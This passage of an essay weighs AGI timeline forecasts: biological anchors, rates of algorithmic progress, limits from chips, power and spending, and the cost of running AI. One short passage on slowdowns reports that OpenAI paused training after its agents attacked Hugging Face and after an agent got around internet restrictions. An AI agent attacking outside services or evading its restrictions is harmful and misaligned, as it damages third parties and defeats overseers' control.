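A rough calculation with Cotra's anchors gives a similar answer. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since mid-2020, they are now about a thousand times as efficient. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would then match a run of about 4 × 10^30 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. That is 400 times the lifetime anchor's median and nearly half the short-horizon anchor's. The medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely, is still about 7,500 times larger. With growth of 10.7 times a year, training runs would reach it in about four years. The calculation assumes that this growth continues and that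 the anchor is right, so it illustrates how the model works rather than predicting when general AI will arrive.

METR's results have not ruled out the short-horizon anchor, although Alexander says they have. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon length is how much experience is needed to judge a change during training. A model can learn from short examples and then do long tasks. Developers still use a lot of computation to train models to predict the next token, which has about the shortest horizon possible, and some of those models can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this makes short horizons more plausible. The short-horizon anchor would lose credibility if training runs went well past 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms without producing a transformative model.

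### Was the method sound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that we can infer little from how much of a resource the brain uses about how much a machine that works differently would need. For example, a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict general AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, and expected AI sooner than Cotra did. In *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post about the dispute, Alexander mentions that Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

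Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy at the time, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She claimed only that building transformative AI by brute force would eventually become affordable, not that developers would build it that way. This is a fair defence of the anchors for setting an outer limit, but a weaker defence of 2050 as a best guess, because a best guess has to take cheaper routes into account.

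Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's conclusion held up better than his reasoning. So far, timelines have shortened mainly because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected, and no new paradigm has replaced them. Yudkowsky had allowed for this too, since he expected AI before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something else overtook it.

Critics of this verdict point to reasoning models, which improve by using more computation when they answer. They say GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each took about a hundred times as much as the one before. They conclude that much of the recent progress came from a kind of scaling that Cotra's model didn't include. That seems right for 2024 and 2025, but it may matter less over the long run, because the extra computation makes every answer more expensive and can eventually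 cost more than hiring a person.

The same critics also object to averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several imperfect methods measure the same thing and their errors partly cancel out. But if nobody knows how a worm's nervous system relates to the computation needed to train a model, including it in the average adds no information. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the date. That defends the median, but it also means that most of the anchors had little effect on the forecast, which depended mainly on one guess about a brain-sized network and on the growth rates.

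To estimate how far 2020 technology lagged behind the brain, Cotra compared other inventions with their counterparts in nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons put human technology about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whose point Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, objected that the comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000.

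This matters because Cotra's model starts with the computation required in 2020 and lets better algorithms reduce it over time. A forecaster who had started with the same requirement in 2000, and assumed that it halved every 2.5 years, would have expected it to be about 250 times lower by 2020. Without evidence about a particular year's algorithms, there is no good reason to start in one year instead of another. The objection mostly affects the comparison with the brain, which is supposed to be the foundation of the whole method. It doesn't apply to everything in the model, because the neural network anchors also use measurements of how much data real networks need.

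Other critics thought Cotra had shown too little uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that she used single values instead of ranges for price trends and algorithmic progress. The anchors look extremely uncertain, but even a small error in a growth rate compounds and can shift the date by decades. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the current median forecast.

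### How fast are algorithms improving?

Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability, by a factor that current estimates put between about 3 and 60 a year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the threefold rate in 2024 from how accurately language models predict text. In their December 2025 paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and a different group placed many benchmarks on a single scale and found a somewhat higher rate. The same month, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a post titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

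The sixtyfold figure compares the first model to reach a given score with later, smaller models that also reach it. Unlike the first developer, the later ones know that the score is achievable, and they can train on text written by stronger models or concentrate on the skills that benchmarks test. These advantages don't necessarily help a developer trying to do something no model has done before.

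A 60-fold reduction each year is also hard to believe as a long-term trend. After four years, the computation needed to match Grok 4 would fall by a factor of 13 million, to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is far less than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. With a threefold reduction each year, it would fall by a factor of 81, to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The gains may also depend on model size. For their 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the main innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small models. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement, but they could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as models grow, especially the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. A small laboratory might therefore see little benefit from an idea that saves a large company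 a lot of computation.

The threefold figure is a better guide than the sixtyfold one for forecasting the most capable systems. The sixtyfold rate is more relevant to how soon many developers could copy a general AI after the first one existed.

### Could general AI run on very little hardware?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, argues in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain's superiority at learning is a reason to think general AI won't need much computation, though most people draw the opposite conclusion. He points out that people learn science, programming and business from one lifetime's experience, using a modest amount of computation. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for programming, so he infers that people must have a general method of learning. He also thinks this method is simple enough for researchers to discover, partly because the cortex has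 a similar structure throughout, whatever each part does.

If all that is true, current language models use so much computation because they learn badly, and a better algorithm could suddenly reduce the amount needed. On the low estimate, a thousand H100s running at peak speed could perform a lifetime's 10^24 operations in 12 days. Many companies and universities could afford that. Byrnes thinks the finished system might run on a single gaming chip.

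The main reply is that the brain proves such an algorithm exists but not that anyone will find it soon. Researchers have studied the cortex for over a century without working out how it learns, and its uniform appearance may hide important differences. The search might also take a lot of computation, especially if good ideas prove useful only in large models, as Gundlach's results suggest. The hardware estimate also depends on the brain's speed. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the same thousand chips would need over three years to do one lifetime's computation, not counting failed attempts. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% partly because she saw no plausible way to improve machines' use of data that much within a few years.

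Byrnes's argument still weakens the popular claim considerably. People's efficient learning is the best evidence that a method needing little computation is possible, so we can't infer from it that general AI must need a lot.

### Could it be impossible to learn from data?

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues are far more pessimistic. In their 2024 paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they argue that no realistic amount of computation could create human-like cognition by learning from data.

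Van Rooij and colleagues base their argument on a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer working in excellent conditions, with as many examples as she wants of what people would do in different situations. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, and it only has to do so somewhat more often than chance. They prove that any method that could always find such a program efficiently could also efficiently solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. If those computer scientists are right, the computation needed grows so fast as situations become more complex that even a computer the size of the Earth would soon be too small. On this view, the success of today's models at many tasks isn't a sign of progress towards a human-like mind.

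The proof assumes that the engineer's method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, including patterns that are extremely hard to detect. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected in a 2024 reply that van Rooij and colleagues hadn't justified this assumption. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, with a lot of structure. Learning methods also favour some kinds of pattern over others, which helps when the real pattern is one they favour. Route planning has a similar gap between theory and practice. Finding the shortest tour of many cities is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, yet programs routinely find the best route through thousands of real ones.

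To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it belongs among the hard cases. Until someone does that, the result is a poor reason to think general AI is impossible. Guerzhoy's reply doesn't show that learning human-like cognition is practical, though, because a problem can be tractable and still need more computation than anyone has. If general AI is defined by its results, it may not need human-like behaviour.

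*The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) makes a narrower case against neural networks, based on their record. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played the equivalent of about 45,000 human years. AlphaStar, which beat professional players at the video game *StarCraft II*, couldn't handle maps it hadn't trained on, though even weak human players could. Sublime concluded that deep networks are poor candidates for general AI. His examples were good evidence about the systems of the time, but newer networks have learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games without that kind of practice.

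The results so far don't fit either Byrnes's or van Rooij's conclusion very well. Nobody has shown that an algorithm that needs little computation is within reach, and the largest known training run used about 500 lifetimes' worth of computation by the low estimate. But if human-like ability were intractable to learn, the gains from extra computation and better algorithms should have shrunk as tasks became longer and more varied, and there is little sign of that yet on tasks a program can check. There is much less evidence about research judgment and skills that a person builds up over months, and a failure to improve at those would be better support for van Rooij's view.

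## Would cost or hardware limits slow the development of general AI?

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. To keep that up, developers need ever more chips, fast memory, electricity and money.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each limit would allow by 2030.

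| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power spread across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the calculation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Extra chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely, because a network's layers have to run one after another. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected developers to hit limits on power first, then on chips.

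So far, developers are on or ahead of that path. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used roughly three times that. Threefold growth a year from Grok 4's level would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. But developers rarely publish the size of their runs, so outsiders can't check whether the trend held in 2026.

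### Chips and memory

According to ITPro, Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. That is very fast for manufacturing, but training runs have grown twice as fast.

If the largest training run in late 2026 takes 4 × 10^27 FLOP, it will need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The sites Epoch AI tracks hold 15.8 million H100-equivalents. If that is 46% of the world's total, the total is about 34 million, and one run would use 3 or 4% of it. If runs keep growing fivefold a year while the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, that share will double each year and pass 100% in about five years.

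Developers would have to slow down well before then, because they share the chips with rivals and need many of them to serve customers. In 2024, Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company could put about a quarter of US AI capacity into one training run. If the same share applied to the world's stock of chips, developers would reach the limit around the end of 2029. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless developers ran them for longer or at lower precision.

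Much of the difficulty in making AI chips comes after the processor is made. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Joining the two requires a specialised process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI named packaging and HBM as the main constraints on chip supply in 2024.

Memory has since become seriously scarce. In December 2025 the manufacturer Micron said it had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it would make in 2026. Micron also says that HBM takes about three times as much silicon wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory, so every extra gigabyte for AI leaves less for phones, laptops and scientific machines.

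The record-low number of newcomers on the November 2026 TOP500 list is consistent with this, and Tom's Hardware reports that the combined speed of all 500 machines rose just 4.4% in six months. The TOP500 organisers say technical progress hasn't slowed and blame AI companies for buying up memory and other parts.

That is good evidence that parts are scarce, but weaker evidence that scarcity is holding AI back, because AI companies outbid other buyers. Some laboratories may also be waiting for the next generation of hardware. The shortage probably hurts small AI developers more than large ones. Five US companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

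Faster chips alone won't meet the growing demand for computation. In the lecture slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Hennessy (2026) estimates that this demand is growing at about twice the rate of GPUs, and notes that each new generation of chip manufacturing takes longer to arrive than the last. He also warns that running many operations in parallel can hide the delay in fetching data from memory but can't make up for a lack of bandwidth.

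### Electricity and grid connections

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts of electricity by Epoch AI's estimate. That is only a little more than 1% of the 477 gigawatts the US generated on average in 2023.

The problem is getting enough power to one site in time. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. The computers at Colossus 2 now draw 1,246 megawatts, already within the 1 to 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected for 2030. But few power stations produce more than 3 gigawatts, and recent ones took about five years to build. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, told data-centre developers in 2024 that a large new connection could take up to seven years.

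A dispute in Pennsylvania shows how such projects can be delayed but still go ahead. Amazon wanted to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant next to its data centre. Two utilities objected that this would let Amazon avoid paying its share of the grid's costs, and in November 2024 federal regulators refused to approve an expansion of the arrangement. The following year, Amazon and the plant's owner replaced it with a larger contract to supply the power through the grid.

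Developers can also generate their own power, as SpaceXAI does with gas turbines around Memphis, or split a training run between several regions. Epoch AI thought the links between data centres would probably be fast enough for this. It estimated that the equipment needed to power GPUs costs about 40% as much as the GPUs themselves and takes three to five years to build after the decision to expand. A company that plans ahead can therefore overcome the power limit by spending more, but one that suddenly needs ten times as much power will have to wait.

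### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Epoch AI said its 2030 forecast would require spending on this scale, which the companies reached four years early.

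Revenue is growing quickly too, but the figures are less reliable. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In September, Axios used unnamed sources to put OpenAI's near $70 billion, weeks after other reports had put it at just over $40 billion. If both figures are right, the companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion a year. If the equipment bought in 2026 lasts five years on average, it will lose about $145 billion in value each year.

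The comparison is rough, because the four companies also use that equipment for advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud computing. AI companies also have to pay for staff and electricity out of their revenue. Still, the comparison suggests that investors are paying for expected rather than current revenue, so spending could fall quickly if customers stopped buying more.

Spending can't grow by 77% a year for long. Four more years at that rate would bring the total to about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the current US economy. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, shows how much the growth in computation depends on rising budgets. A leading training system with 100,000 H100 chips cost $4 to $5 billion. The Abilene site has 400,000 to 500,000 newer Blackwell chips and costs roughly $25 billion, or about $55,000 per chip including everything around it.

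By the essay's estimates, the speed of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.4-fold. The rest comes from spending about 2.5 times as much each year. If budgets stopped growing, speed would take nearly four years to increase as much as it now does in one.

Cost seems the most likely cause of a lasting slowdown, probably around the end of the decade. It is also the hardest limit to predict. A company that could sell the work of a general AI might justify spending that looks absurd today, while a disappointing year could make the slowdown start sooner.

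### Is computing close to its physical limits?

Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that the problem is more fundamental than supply. He thinks many forecasters treat intelligence as an abstract idea and forget that "computation is physical" (quoted in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025).

He argues that a useful calculation has to bring information from far away and combine it with information nearby. A memory that holds more is physically larger, so its contents are on average farther from the processor and slower to reach. He thinks the transformer is already close to the best balance between memory size and speed, which leaves little room for a better design.

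He then argues that each equal step in ability takes a multiple of the resources the previous step took. For years, better GPUs supplied much of that increase. In his view, GPUs stopped improving in performance for their cost around 2018, and later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as shorter numbers, dedicated matrix circuits and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). He expected the remaining improvements to run out soon and thought scaling had perhaps one or two years left. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, and collecting training data for that with robots is slow and expensive.

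Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, replied that same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and finished models often use less than 10%, according to his company's summary, *Research POV* (2025). Better software could recover some of the unused speed. Fu also points out that the models available at the time had been trained on old hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of clusters with over 100,000 of the latest chips.

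Both men were partly describing the same facts. Raising a training run from 20% to 40% of peak speed doubles its useful computation, but a developer can't keep doing that. Even going from 20% to 100% would only multiply useful computation by five, which equals about 14 months of growth if computation quadruples each year.

The move to 4-bit numbers, which Fu also mentions, has the same limitation. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the company's 4-bit format trains Llama 3.1 405B 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit numbers and triples peak speed when running a model. Converting DeepSeek-R1 to this format kept its scores within about 1% on most tests. These are the vendor's own figures, but they suggest that Fu was right about the unused room. They also fit Dettmers's description of one-time gains, since there are few bits left to remove. Another 4-bit format needed 36% more training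 text to reach the same accuracy, which offset part of the saving.

An older Epoch AI model, *Predicting GPU Performance*, supports Dettmers's view of the hardware more than it supports his conclusion. It predicts that GPUs of the current kind will stop improving between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors can't shrink further. They would then reach 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, which is about 1.5 to 15 times the speed of an H100 (about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s).

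But manufacturers could still make more chips even if individual chips stopped improving. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate sources of growth, each with its own limit. Dettmers's argument holds only if all three run out before general AI arrives. He can't show that without knowing how much computation general AI takes, which nobody knows.

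Dettmers's older comments on density have a similar gap. In a forum discussion, he wrote that silicon packed as densely as a brain would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it anyway. He may be right, but a data centre can spread its chips over a much larger space. This makes communication slower and uses more energy, which raises the cost of the system without making it impossible.

Whether progress is slow also depends on how it is measured. Dettmers sees linear progress that requires exponentially more resources, which fairly describes many test scores. On METR's measure, however, the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially along with resources.

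Fu's case has a weak premise too. He can show that developers will probably get more useful computation from their chips, but that leads to general AI only if more computation is what current methods need. By January 2026, the two were debating on The MAD Podcast, where they agreed that AI agents were already useful, according to the notes to *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). Dettmers advised people to use them or be left behind. He gave scaling until the end of 2027, and nothing so far suggests that scaling has ended.

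### Must general AI use energy as brain simulations do?

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan made a different physical argument in *The Energy Challenges of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). They start with the energy that computers use to simulate brains, which is far more than brains use, and multiply it because a superintelligence would have to outdo a whole society of cooperating people. The result exceeds the energy supply of an industrial country, so they conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely with current kinds of computers.

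The detailed mouse simulation on Fugaku implied that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If that figure is right, H100s running at peak efficiency would need 1.4 gigawatts to do it, and about 2,500 such simulations would use all the electricity in the world.

A language model needs far less power than this. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B, writing ten tokens a second, needs about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That takes less than 6 watts at the same efficiency, or a bit over 100 watts at the 5% utilisation that Fu considers typical of finished models. Llama writes fluent prose and programs on about a ten-millionth of the power that the simulation estimate would suggest for a brain. However, Llama isn't a general AI, and a general AI may well need much more power.

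So the conclusion depends on the premise that AI must reproduce the brain's workings, and today's systems are strong evidence against that premise, at least for the abilities they have. Stiefel and Coggan also consider superintelligence, whereas an estimate for a general AI that did one person's work wouldn't need to be multiplied by a population.

### How much would a slowdown delay progress?

Safety concerns, not a shortage of hardware, caused the best-known interruptions to AI development in 2026. OpenAI paused some training in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around internet restrictions. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

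A shortage would act more gradually. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computation would affect METR's time horizon. In this model, developers use some computation to train larger AI models and some to run experiments that lead to better algorithms, so slower growth in computation also slows the improvement of algorithms.

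Let *C* be the computation used for training and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms, so that *A* × *C* is the effective computation. The time horizon *Y* then follows a power law:

*Y* ∝ (*A* × *C*)^0.454

Each tenfold increase in effective computation makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the exponent from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. They represent algorithmic progress with a standard economic model of research, in which new ideas get harder to find. In this model, the long-run growth rate of *A* is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computation. They cite a separate estimate for OpenAI that puts this multiple at about 0.95.

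If computation grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve by a factor of 4^0.95, or about 3.7, and effective computation grows about 15-fold. Raising 15 to the power 0.454 gives a horizon that grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's original trend.

If computation grows only twofold a year, algorithms improve 1.9-fold, so effective computation grows 3.9-fold and the horizon takes 14 months to double. In this scenario, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the horizon.

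The table applies the model to a jump from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The last row assumes that budgets stop growing and only the price of computation improves.

| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time for the horizon to double | Time from 16 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
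| 4 times | 3.7 times | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 2 times | 1.9 times | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 28 months | 7.9 years |

OpenAI forecasts that its spending growth will slow around 2028. Using those forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years, because the horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

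These dates already look late, because the horizon grew faster in 2026 than the seven-month trend they are based on. Faster growth also shortens the delay. If models reach a one-month horizon by early 2028, as the first row suggests, they will do so before the slowdown has had much effect. The slowdown could still delay longer tasks.

The model could also underestimate the delay. In the tests on Llama and Qwen, the benefit of extra computation seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues included this, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. They don't consider their test decisive, since it covers only two model families. It also doesn't measure skills that METR's tasks leave out.

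### Could better algorithms make up the difference?

If computation grew only twofold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 7.5-fold annually to keep the horizon doubling every seven months. That is twice the current rate in the worked example and four times the model's predicted rate after a slowdown. If computation grew 1.4-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve nearly 11-fold. Some published estimates of algorithmic progress are that high, but those most relevant to leading models are closer to threefold.

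Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, rather than researchers, limit the rate of discovery. This assumption rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. When the team added researchers to the model, halving the growth of computation slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

That small change assumes the research staff grows about 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. AI systems could increase the supply of research labour much faster. On the same figures, total research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to offset the slowdown completely. Running more copies of a good AI researcher might provide that for a while, but the copies would need some of the same chips as their experiments.

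In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers expected limits on computation to somewhat slow growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, with extra work on algorithms making up part of the loss. They also thought AI would probably automate much of AI research once it could complete tasks that take people tens of hours. The best models may now be able to do this, so the next year or two should show whether the researchers were right. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate while growth in computation slowed, that would be strong evidence that AI labour can replace experiments.

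Dettmers's own recent work shows that software can greatly improve a small model's results on a small budget. Dettmers (2026) describes starting with a small open model that solved almost none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real programs. The model often copied function names incorrectly. Software that corrected the names raised its score to 7%, and repairing its incomplete commands raised it to 14%. Further changes raised it to 24%, about level with GPT-4o, a much larger model. He later built better coding agents with a team of five and only 32 GPUs.

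Savings like these help small laboratories catch up more than they help the leaders advance. His later agents also learned from stronger models' work. These agents show that a model's score can badly understate what it could do with better software around it, but they don't show that 32 GPUs would be enough to develop the first general AI.

### What would general AI cost to run?

People often argue that the brain's advantage in energy efficiency hardly matters. If a machine as capable as a person used 10,000 times as much power as the brain, it would draw 200 kilowatts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $20 an hour, less than the median US wage of about $24.

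The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the cost of the hardware. An H100 needs up to 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead, so 200 kilowatts can run about 118 of them. At $45,000 each, including its share of the rest of the data centre, they cost $5.3 million. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about $121 an hour, six times the cost of the electricity.

The total of about $141 an hour is more than most people earn, though some lawyers and consultants charge more. By this estimate, an H100 costs about $1.20 an hour to own and power. A median wage would pay for 20 of them, which together use about 1,700 times as much power as a brain. So a machine could be over a thousand times less energy-efficient than a person and still cost less than the median wage, but at 10,000 times it would cost more.

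The answer again depends on how much computation a brain does, if general AI needs as much.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | H100s at peak speed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $1.20 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $120 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $1,200 |
| 10^21 | 1 million | $1.2 million |

Chips never run at their peak, so the real costs would be several times higher. Memory could raise them further. Even on the low estimate, storing a brain's synapses would take 1,250 H100s, which would cost $1,500 an hour. Copies with the same parameters could share that cost, but copies that each kept learning couldn't do so as easily. A general AI that learned on the job as people do might therefore be much more expensive to run than one that relied on notes.

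A machine, however, can work all night and needs no office. It may also finish a task faster than a person, so comparing cost per hour can be misleading. Employers care about the cost of finished work, including failed attempts. By that measure, Epoch AI spent about $44,000 for each Erdős problem that GPT-6 Astra solved. That may be a good price for solving a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. On ARC-AGI-3 games, though, Astra cost nearly 20 times as much as a person.

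### Are these costs falling?

The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability is falling. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

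The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are an extreme example of falling costs. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored slightly higher for less than $12 per puzzle. Some of that drop may come from training on similar puzzles, so the cost of unfamiliar work has probably fallen less.

The best performance has often become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. A model that reasons at length can write ten times as many tokens to answer the same question, so even if each token costs a fifth as much as before, the answer costs twice as much. Falling token prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a task, especially when developers use the savings to let models think for longer.

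Prices can also differ from costs. A company can sell below cost to win customers, and a shortage of memory or chips can raise prices even while the technology improves.

The first general AI could well be too expensive for most jobs. If it cost $1,200 an hour and its price then fell as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found, it would cost no more than the median hourly wage within about two and a half years. If the price fell threefold each year, this would take about three and a half years.
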